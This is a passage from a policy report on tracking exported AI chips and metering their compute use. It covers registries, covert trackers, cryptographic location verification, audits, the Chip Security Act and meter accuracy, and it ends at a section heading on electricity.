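*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that one body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after it has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If responsibility instead passed to each new owner, the small resellers that are hardest to supervise would make the most important entries.

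Even an incomplete registry would identify the last company that reported having a chip. Smugglers won't report their sales, and foreign resellers may not report legitimate ones unless their governments require it. But with a registry, BIS could have looked up the Shanghai rack's serial numbers itself, without relying on Gigabyte's sales records, and asked the Malaysian customer where the rack went next.

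Congress may soon require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to impose that requirement. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the act into the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination would count as such a mechanism. If Commerce chose inventories alone, tracking chips on the way to the destination would still depend on shipping papers.

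### Covert trackers

In August 2025, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments under investigation, citing two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Five others in the server trade knew of trackers, usually hidden in the packaging, in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

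BIS typically takes part in these tracking operations, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes do. Agents may act with administrative approval or get a judge's warrant. A warrant makes the results easier to use in a criminal trial. Customs agents used the technique as early as 1985, when they put a tracker in a crate that Hughes Aircraft was exporting.

A tracker can reveal that a crate has gone to China when its papers list Malaysia as the destination, and it works while the chips are sending no signal. But it tracks only the box or server it is attached to, and someone can remove it. Two resellers of controlled chips in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities use them. Trackers can help build a case against a particular suspect, but they can't account for the chips in ordinary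 shipments, which carry no tracker.

### Limiting the stock that waits

Keeping fewer chips in storage, and for less time, reduces the number that can disappear unnoticed. But an approval that expires gives the buyer a reason to take delivery early, even if its data center isn't ready. For example, the UAE companies G42 and Core42 can buy advanced chips without a license only until April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise, according to EnterpriseAM.

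A supplier could instead deliver in batches, sending each only when the site has the power, cooling and racks for it. In 2025, the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to G42, and the same number to Humain, a Saudi company. If a supplier shipped 35,000 at once, about 1.9 billion TPP of capacity could be waiting in a warehouse. If it sent five batches of 7,000, each after the last was running, at most 378 million TPP could be waiting. A few chips will fail to start, so requiring every chip to be running before the next shipment would hold up every batch. Releasing the next batch when 90 percent of the last is running would raise the maximum number of chips waiting to only 7,700.

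The burden falls mainly on the partner, which would have to trust the supplier to keep later batches available and could lose time if one hall ran late. Someone must also confirm that the site is ready. CNAS suggested that exporters of large volumes could be required to visit the customer's facilities before or after shipment, which would let them check this.

If chips have to arrive early, the supplier could keep possession of them in its own warehouse near the site, or the partner could store the crates under numbered seals and cameras. For nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and Avellar and Grunewald propose similar cameras for data centers. They also describe a nuclear monitoring system that adds laser scanners, so that someone who faked the video would have to fake the laser data too. Somebody has to check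 the contents of each crate before it is sealed, because seals and cameras can only show that nobody touched it afterward.

An installation deadline would limit how long chips could sit in storage. For example, a license could give the holder 90 days after arrival to install each chip, return it or explain the delay. Officials would then have reason to ask about a missing server within three months, rather than at the next inspection, though the deadline would not physically stop anyone from taking the chips.

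The first attestation at power-on would close the shipping record. A verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key in the record. If the signature is valid, the status changes to "installed". Chips that never attest stay on the list of open shipments. The number has to be new each time so that nobody can replay an old answer. A replica with the right sticker would fail because it lacks the private key. A real chip in the wrong country could still pass, so the verifier also needs evidence of the chip's location, from an inspection or a location check.

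| Measure | Position for AI chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export papers and filings | In use |
| Covert trackers | In use, for selected investigations |
| Central registry | Proposed |
| Delivery in tranches | An option; no public rule described above requires it |
| Sealed or supervised storage | In use for nuclear material; similar cameras proposed for data centers |
| Installation deadline | An option; no public rule described above requires it |
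| First attestation at power-on | Advanced chips have the necessary keys; the shipping rules described above don't require it |

Individual licenses are confidential, so some of them may already contain conditions of this kind.

### What happened with weapons in Ukraine

The United States has more experience tracking delivered weapons than delivered chips. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program monitors arms given or sold to foreign governments, with stricter rules for sensitive items such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and night vision devices. Officials must assess the security of the partner's storage sites for these items and inventory each item by serial number. The first inventory is due within 90 days of the item's entry in the central database, and each later one is due within 365 days of the previous inventory.

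The system fell behind after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By June 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in sensitive equipment sent there, or 59 percent by value, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Staff were scarce and access was dangerous. Defense One's *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine* (2024) reported that one location had a single inspector available to inventory equipment sent to several logistics hubs. Inspectors also could not travel to the front line.

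The records also started too late. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) explains that the military services often failed to send serial numbers to the database before shipment. The database's managers frequently did not learn of an item until someone counted it in Poland or Ukraine.

By May 2024, the share of items that were overdue had fallen from 60 percent to 12 percent, although the total value of the equipment had grown to $2.61 billion. Ukraine's forces had begun sending quarterly inventories, and the services were providing serial numbers earlier. In a sample of 141 items sent directly from US stocks or sales, 137 were in the database within 45 days of transfer.

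Some of this improvement came from write-offs. When Ukraine reported that an item had been fired, lost or destroyed, officials marked it inactive and it no longer counted as overdue. That is proper accounting, but the published figures don't separate these items from those that someone inventoried. Overdue items were not necessarily stolen. The auditors thought Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of the missiles that nobody inventoried.

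Tracking remained weak for weapons that other countries passed on to Ukraine. In a sample of 175 such items, 52 had no inventory data. The State Department approved these transfers, but often nobody told the officials who kept the accounts, and only two of 13 US offices in the sending countries said they consistently heard about actual shipments. In one case, officials added Stinger missiles to Ukraine's list after the State Department approved a transfer, but the US office in the sending country believed the missiles had never left. Chip resales carry the same risks, so a registry should record a new holder when the chips arrive, with a receipt, rather than when someone approves the sale.

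Tracking improved in Ukraine but worsened in Israel. Noury (2025) reported on a later audit, which found that the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. AI chips should be easier to count than missiles because they aren't used up and most are kept in large buildings that inspectors can visit. But the Israeli figures suggest that a serial-number system can decline quickly without funding for the staff who run it.

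### Failed, returned and destroyed chips

Some chips will leave the inventory for innocent reasons, and each removal needs an entry giving the reason. Hardware failures should be fairly rare. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found that about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, an operator with 35,000 chips would replace about 158 a year. In 2023, CNAS used older data to guess a rate of about 5 percent for A100s, or 1,750 replacements a year for the same operator. The lower figure comes from one center, so it can't serve as a limit, but an operator reporting ten times that rate should be able to explain the failures.

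After a chip fails, its record should still show who holds it and where it is. If the operator sends it back for repair, the record should show the courier's receipt and then the manufacturer's. The replacement gets its own record, linked to the old one. The Pentagon follows a similar practice for some damaged weapons, which go from Ukraine to US contractors for repair or "demilitarization", the removal of their military function. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025) notes that the holder needs written permission from the State Department before disposing of the weapons.

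"Lost" and "destroyed" should be separate entries. The Pentagon treats an item as lost when nobody can account for it and nobody knows that it was destroyed. By November 2023, Ukraine had reported $62.2 million worth of sensitive items as lost or destroyed, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024). Where the reports gave a date of loss, the final report took an average of 301 days, about ten times the limit. The follow-up evaluation found that Ukrainian forces had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended and later reported them on hand.

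War can also damage data centers. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reported that in September, AWS announced it could not restore access to resources and data held only in one of its three UAE zones and was replacing the affected infrastructure.

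That statement describes a service that AWS can't restore, but gives no count of servers or chips destroyed. A rack that has lost its power and network connection may be undamaged, and some chips in a flooded room may still work. If an operator wrote off a whole site after a strike like this, working chips could leave the building without appearing in anyone's accounts. Iranian state media claimed that a later missile attack had "destroyed" the Bahrain site, but that claim isn't enough evidence to record any particular chip as destroyed.

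After such a strike, the operator should first mark every chip in the damaged rooms as unaccounted for, using the last inventory. It can then update each entry as crews recover equipment and read the serial numbers, adding photographs and a disposal certificate for each destroyed chip. An outside witness would strengthen the evidence. Any chips too badly burned to identify should stay listed as unaccounted for. The registry should also keep the keys of all written-off chips, so that the verifier will know a write-off was wrong if the chip ever attests again.

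## Checking that installed chips are still in place

A chip's record can be right on the day the operator installs it and wrong a month later. Regulators and suppliers have five main ways to find out whether the chip is still there. Timing its answers over a network costs the least per chip. Video checks, requests to send a chip back and visits by inspectors cost more, roughly in that order. The last three columns of this table give ratings by Avellar and Grunewald:

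| Check | What a pass shows | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed network answer | A running chip with the right key is within some distance of a known server | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Video walkthrough | Equipment with the right labels was in front of the camera | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Fixed cameras | The equipment in view hasn't moved | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
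| Random return request | The holder could deliver a particular chip within a day or two | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| On-site inspection | The sampled chips were in the building that day | Established | High | Invasive |

A "high" rating means state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms and smuggling brokers would all find the check hard to evade. A "medium" check has gaps that a sophisticated opponent could use. The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, not test results.

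Another team set a stricter standard. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers behind CSET's September report. His team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timed answers and physical inspections met all four requirements. Video and mail-in inspections, which resemble return requests, were not secure enough. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed answers in any of them. The two teams agree about the cheapest check and the most expensive one, but disagree about return requests.

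### Timing a chip's answer

The cheapest check times a chip's answer to the signed challenge that it can also answer when it first powers on. This is usually called delay-based, or ping-based, location verification. It relies on landmarks, which are servers that the verifier trusts, in locations it knows. A landmark sends the chip a random number and measures the time until the signed answer arrives. If the signature is valid, the landmark uses that time to calculate how far away the chip could be at most.

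Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. For a round trip of t milliseconds:

maximum distance = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds through fiber.

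Only a fast answer is strong evidence of a chip's location, because cables take detours, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A chip just across the water in Johor might take 40 milliseconds to answer over a bad connection, which would also be consistent with a chip in Shanghai. The verifier would then have to measure again or ask the operator about its network. Deliberate delay can also obscure a chip's location, but it can't make a distant chip look close.

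Each landmark places the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that such methods can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is accurate to within 3 to 100 meters, but its signals are unreliable inside data centers and can be faked for as little as $200.

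A later outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains how a working system could improve on the simple bound. The landmarks, which are known distances apart, first time signals between themselves to measure how delay relates to distance on the real network. They then set the maximum distance for each delay so that about 95 percent of their observations fall below it. This gives a tighter estimate than the speed of light alone, but it will sometimes wrongly indicate that a chip has moved. Each landmark therefore takes about 20 measurements and keeps the fastest, and the verifier compares results over hours or days before raising an alarm.

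The owner has to configure the firewall to let the messages through. Most AI chips can't send and receive these messages on their own, so the server's CPU relays them. The CPU must not be able to copy the chip's key or use it from elsewhere.

Experiments cited in the outline located machines to within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and about as precisely in the United States with 450. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An error of 100 km hardly matters in Kuala Lumpur, which is far from China, but it matters in Taiwan, where the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. The outline therefore recommends placing landmarks more densely in Taiwan and near the border between the two Koreas.

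### Nvidia's software and the cost of landmarks

A rudimentary version of location verification has already worked on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia has been developing its own version, which would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers Nvidia runs.

Nvidia's tool for this purpose is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as optional software for managing large numbers of chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on each server, reads operating data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service managed by Nvidia. The tool works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It supports cryptographic attestation only for the two newer generations, so its evidence of an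 H100's identity is weaker.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, specialize in renting out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Bloomberg estimated Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia gave no start date. It also didn't explain how it would determine where chips are during an audit, so outsiders can't yet judge how hard the check would be to evade.

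The announced requirement leaves out other buyers, such as universities and ministries that run their own chips. A smuggler posing as one of them would not have to install the software. It is free, however, and some sellers expect it to help with licensing. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, said his company would adopt it if that helped customers in Malaysia get approval for chips. He also worried that vetted customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance".

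CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. Nvidia knows its chips in detail, but it also earns money from the customers it would be checking. If the tool showed that a large customer's chips were missing, Nvidia would have to choose between reporting it promptly and protecting its next sale.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost less than $1 million. A network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if spread over a million chips. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimates differ widely, but even the highest is small compared with the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case.

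### Silent chips and misleading answers

A chip can give a timed answer only if it is running and connected. Some legitimate data centers keep their machines off outside networks for security, so they would need another kind of check. In other data centers, a chip may stop responding because it has failed, the operator has switched it off, or someone has moved it.

Failure to respond will probably be the most common sign of diversion, since smugglers would not want a chip's response to reveal its location. A regulator needs a rule for unresponsive chips before the checks begin. If 1 percent of a fleet of 35,000 chips were down for maintenance on a given day, 350 would not respond, too many for inspectors to visit each time. The rule could give the operator a few days to reconnect each chip or show it on camera. A lasting change in a chip's usual response time is another reason to ask questions,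 although IAPS notes that network changes can also cause one.

The signature protects the check only while the private key stays inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls key extraction the main security problem, because anyone with the key could give a false location. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before countries could rely on this method to police one another. An unusually fast private link could also make a chip appear closer than it is if its distance is estimated from ordinary internet delays, and an attacker who controlled a landmark could falsify its measurements. The design in the later outline tolerates a minority of compromised landmarks by comparing results across landmarks.

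A chip's correct location also doesn't show who is using it, as with the chips INF Tech rented in Jakarta. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* raises this as an objection to tracking chips at all.

### Checking by video

When a chip stops responding, a video call is often the quickest way to look for it. In the walkthrough that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first sends its license, a rack map and an inventory with serial numbers. An employee then follows an auditor's directions on camera, showing the outside of the facility, the server rooms and the rack labels. The auditor chooses which racks or servers to open and which serial numbers to read.

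Real-time AI video could replace a genuine feed, so the auditor also makes requests that nobody could have prepared for, such as asking someone to hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. The camera should attach signed times and locations to the recording. Afterward, the auditor compares the racks and serial numbers with the company's records.

Fixed cameras cost more to install but keep filming after the call ends. Each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate so that the auditor can confirm which device produced the footage. Each would also be in view of at least one other camera. United Nations inspectors in Iraq similarly used remote-controlled cameras to monitor test stands for missile engines.

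Both methods mostly show the outside of the equipment. Employees can also share screens from the data center's management software, but the operator controls that software. An auditor would learn more by supplying a random number during the call and having the selected chip sign it.

### Asking for chips back

In a return request, BIS or an auditor draws serial numbers at random from the registry and tells the holders to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there check each chip against the records and send it back. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established courier, such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to send a chip from an unauthorized place.

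Data centers already swap out failed chips, and BIS could lend the operator a replacement from a reserve stock. The burden of removing a chip still depends on the hardware. An operator can remove a single H100 module from a server, but would probably have to pull out a whole tray of four chips from one of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks.

The US offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Their "high" rating seems too generous if the staff only read the label. If the staff had the chip sign a number in a test server, a relabeled chip or a replica would fail, which would answer at least part of CSET's objection about security.

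### Sending inspectors

For an on-site inspection, the company sends the same documents as for a video check, along with its shipping and receiving logs and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors choose a random sample of chips, read their serial numbers and compare the racks with the inventory. They take photographs marked with the time and place, and write a report that lists any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

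Even without a reliable inventory, inspectors can tell from a short visit that a building is too small to hold the thousands of chips supposedly installed there. But they can't find a site that nobody has told them about. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where the IAEA's heavy reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons program.

BIS has few people to send on site visits. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close its resource gap. They would reserve visits for high-risk exports and for sites where a cheaper check has raised suspicion. Private auditors could do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

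Inspectors on a site visit can be deceived about both the equipment and the people present. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that replica servers carried copied serial number stickers and that one defendant attended an inspection disguised as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Checking names against a list sent in advance would guard against this kind of impersonation.

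To detect a substituted chip with a copied label, inspectors need live attestation, because the copied label matches the shipping list as well as the real one does. They should choose the server themselves and connect to it directly, or a real chip elsewhere might answer the attestation request. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so they could read many labels and attest a smaller random sample of chips.

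### How many chips to check

Checking a random sample can reveal a large gap quickly, while a small gap takes far more work. Suppose a fraction f of the chips is missing. One random check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is present. For n checks, the chance that all of them do so is about (1 − f)ⁿ, which gives:

chance of finding at least one missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent are missing, 59 checks give 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 percent. For a 95 percent chance in general, the inspector needs about 3 ÷ f checks. This is what that means for a fleet of 35,000 chips, the number that the United States approved for G42:

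| Share missing | Chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,500 | 29 |
| 5% | 1,750 | 59 |
| 1% | 350 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 175 | 598 |

An inspector who made only 59 checks would have about a 26 percent chance of noticing that 175 chips were missing. If the missing chips were Nvidia B300s, they would total about 9.5 million TPP, close to the remote-access threshold of 12 million.

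The number of checks needed depends much less on the size of the fleet than on the share of chips missing. If the same share is missing, a site with 350,000 chips would need about as many checks as one with 35,000. The formula overstates the number of checks needed at small sites, because an inspector doesn't check the same chip twice. In a fleet of 1,000 chips with five missing, 450 checks are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is missing.

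The calculation assumes that the inspector picks which chips to check, that the operator has no time to bring missing chips back, and that a check always exposes a replica. The last assumption fails if the inspector reads only labels. If a check catches half of the replicas, the inspector needs 119 checks instead of 59 to find a 5 percent gap. No number of checks will find replicas that are good enough to pass every time.

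Chips also tend to go missing in groups. Finding one missing 72-chip rack by sampling individual chips from 35,000 would take about 1,450 checks, but the chips fill only about 486 racks, which an inspector can count in an afternoon. A sensible visit would start by counting every rack and then sample chips inside them. Checks based on response time don't require sampling, because a landmark network can query every connected chip.

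### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress may soon require some of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, which might include periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version that would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

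Under the committee's text, Commerce must require a checking mechanism, and it could choose timed network answers instead of audits or inventories. The mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An operator that knew the date could bring chips back for the day, so the sampling formula would provide no evidence about the rest of the year. Commerce could add a requirement for random or short-notice audits in its own rules.

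In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require location software from foreign neoclouds, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

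As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not yet passed the annual defense bill that is to include the act, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that negotiators had changed the act little and expected to release the full bill within days. The administration could still lobby for changes. If the act becomes law in December with the committee's deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

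### Whether tracking makes chips less secure

Critics argue that a location check could make the machines it checks less secure. The check needs a route through the data center's firewall and software that can use the chip's identity key. It also produces a list of where valuable chips are. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) says the act builds an "attack surface", a set of points where an intruder could try to get in. The paper also objects that attaching the act to the defense bill has limited debate.

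Foreign partners also have reason to worry if an American company runs the landmarks. A partner's government would be giving that company a continuing record of where the partner's computers are, and US officials might obtain it. CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology.

Supporters reply that the act doesn't demand anything so intrusive. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. The center describes this as an explicit ban, but the quoted clause leaves manufacturers free to add a kill switch. Supporters also stress that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are, and that audits could be used for data centers with no outside connection, as the center notes in its explainer.

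The surveillance objection is weaker against a simple timed answer, which reveals a chip's rough position to a supplier that already knows the delivery address. Fleet Intelligence also collects operating data, which can show how hard the chips are working. The security objection depends more on the details of the software. A small program that only signs random numbers gives an attacker less to exploit than one that reads operating data from every server, and outside researchers can examine the smaller program more thoroughly.

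A partner that didn't want its chips to contact American servers could ask for audits instead, if Commerce allowed them. It would then have to let inspectors into its server rooms, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as the more invasive check.

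## Metering how much compute is used

A location check can show that 757 H100s are still in a data hall in Johor, but not whether they ran all year or sat idle. That requires measuring the chips' work while they run. The US remote-access threshold doesn't require this measurement because it is based on capacity. But a future license condition could cap the FLOP a foreign cloud company provides to certain customers, and Avellar and Grunewald designed their compute provisioning audit for that case.

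### The formula and its terms

The audit calculates each customer's total like this:

FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The number of chips comes from the operator's inventory, and the active seconds come from its logs of which jobs ran where. Both are easy to count, as long as the logs record running time and not just reserved time.

The peak rate comes from the manufacturer, and outsiders can check it against the chip's design. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) derives it for the H100. The chip has 132 processing units, each of which performs up to 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the three gives 989 trillion FLOP/s. Other parts of the chip can run at 1.98 billion cycles per second, and using that figure would overstate the peak by 8 percent.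 Assuming the wrong number format causes a larger error, since the H100's peak doubles at 8 bits.

Utilization is the least certain term. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia found that training jobs on a group of the company's clusters averaged about 20 percent over two weeks, below the healthy range of 35 to 50 percent. One robotics training run on 256 H100s became 2.5 times as efficient after engineers removed a leftover debugging setting. An auditor who assumes 40 percent for every customer could easily misjudge an honest customer's compute use by a factor of two.

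The record also has to specify which operations it counts. Training programs often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory. "Model FLOP" counts each operation once, while "hardware FLOP" includes the repeats. A developer may report the size of a training run in model FLOP, but a meter on the chip will give a figure closer to hardware FLOP.

### A year just under the threshold

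The 757 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824, just under the 12 million at which BIS requires a license. If they run all year at 40 percent utilization, the formula gives:

757 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Changing how the customer uses the chips changes this total, but not their TPP:

| Use of the 757 chips | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit work at 40% utilization, all year | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
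| The same work, a tenth of the time | 9.4 × 10²³ |
| 16-bit work at 20% utilization, all year | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit work at 40% utilization, all year | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

Small errors matter most near a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A year-long training run on these chips would stay below that threshold at 40 percent utilization and exceed it at 43 percent.

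### The meters compared

No single meter supplies every term of the formula. Some count chip-hours, others measure how hard the chips worked, and most depend on equipment that the operator controls:

| Meter | Who controls it | What it measures | Accuracy | Readiness | What a dishonest operator could misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Operator | Which chips each job held, and when | Good for chip-hours; no measure of work done | In use | Missing jobs, or jobs under the wrong customer |
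| Billing records | Operator, though customers keep their invoices | Chip-hours sold | Good for hours sold; blank for the operator's own use | In use | Unbilled hours |
| Device counters | Operator, through the chip's software | How busy the chip's matrix units are | Off by about 6 percentage points per job on average | In use for efficiency, not for inspections | Altered or missing readings, or the wrong number format |
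| Built-in power sensor | Operator | The chip's power draw | Within 5% for power, with gaps; much worse for FLOP | In use | Altered or missing readings |
| External power meter | Inspector or electricity supplier | Energy entering a rack or building | Good for energy; weak for FLOP | In use for buildings; proposed for inspections | What work the energy paid for |
| Network taps and other outside sensors | Both sides, after joint vetting | Samples of data traffic, heat or electromagnetic signals | Indirect, and not yet established for FLOP | Proposed | What the traffic or signal represents |
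| On-chip meter | Chip maker and whoever issues the allowance | Operations performed | Potentially very good, but untested | Years of development needed | Little, unless the chip's security fails |

### Logs and bills

Cloud companies already have most of the data they need to roughly estimate how much compute a customer has used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls this estimate the theoretical compute budget. It is the peak rate of the chips assigned to the customer, multiplied by the time they were available and an assumed utilization. Providers usually have good records of that time because they bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours and reserved machines in units from days to months. The paper contrasts this estimate with an empirical budget, which uses readings from the hardware.

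*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records as deployable now. Their main weakness is coverage. A ministry that runs its own chips has no invoices for that use, and one provider's records don't show what a customer rents elsewhere. An operator could also leave its own jobs out of its records. A customer's copy of the bill is a useful check on the operator, unless the two collude.

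When nobody has measured utilization, Avellar and Grunewald would let the provider multiply billed hours by a default utilization rate. This is acceptable for finding the largest customers, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular customer stayed below a FLOP limit. If the default is 40 percent, a customer who actually reached 60 percent did 50 percent more computation than the report states. A cautious regulator could set the default near the highest utilization that good engineers achieve and let customers who want a lower figure submit readings.

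### The chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips count the clock cycles in which their Tensor Cores are working. These matrix units do nearly all the arithmetic in AI models. To estimate utilization, Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of busy cycles by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. This method doesn't require the customer to change its program or the operator to look at it.

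The Nvidia team tested this on matrix multiplications of known size, running 500 in each number format. On the H100, the estimates were off by an average of 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the format. Most of the error arose because the chip divides matrices into fixed-size tiles and fills the incomplete ones with zeros, so it performs extra operations that don't contribute to the result. After the team corrected for this padding, the average error was at most half a percentage point.

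The counters matched the training software less closely on real jobs. Across 608 training jobs on H100s in August and September 2025, the two utilization figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of average utilization. About 79 percent of jobs were within 10 points, and nearly 7 percent were more than 20 points apart. The differences largely canceled out across jobs, so average utilization was 25.0 percent according to the counters and 25.1 percent according to the software. Counters are therefore more accurate for a whole data center's total than for a small customer's.

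The software caused the worst disagreements the team investigated. For one job on 288 chips, it reported 54 percent utilization when the hardware counters showed 26 percent. Its formula had assumed larger calculations than the model was performing, and the corrected figure was 18 percent. The error was unintentional, but it made the reported work about three times too high. An auditor shouldn't accept a developer's FLOP total without some reading from the hardware.

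The counters show how busy the matrix units are, but not which number format they are using. The same reading on an H100 could mean a given number of 16-bit operations or twice as many 8-bit ones. On Nvidia's newer GB200, 4-bit work can run at four times the 16-bit rate. The auditor needs to either get the format from another source or weight each operation by its bit length, as BIS does when it calculates TPP.

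The other limit of existing counters is security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the cheapest basis for a governance meter but the least secure against a determined opponent. Nvidia built them for debugging, and the operator can access them through the chip's firmware. An auditor can use them when the operator has little reason to cheat, or alongside a meter that the operator doesn't control.

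### Estimating work from electricity

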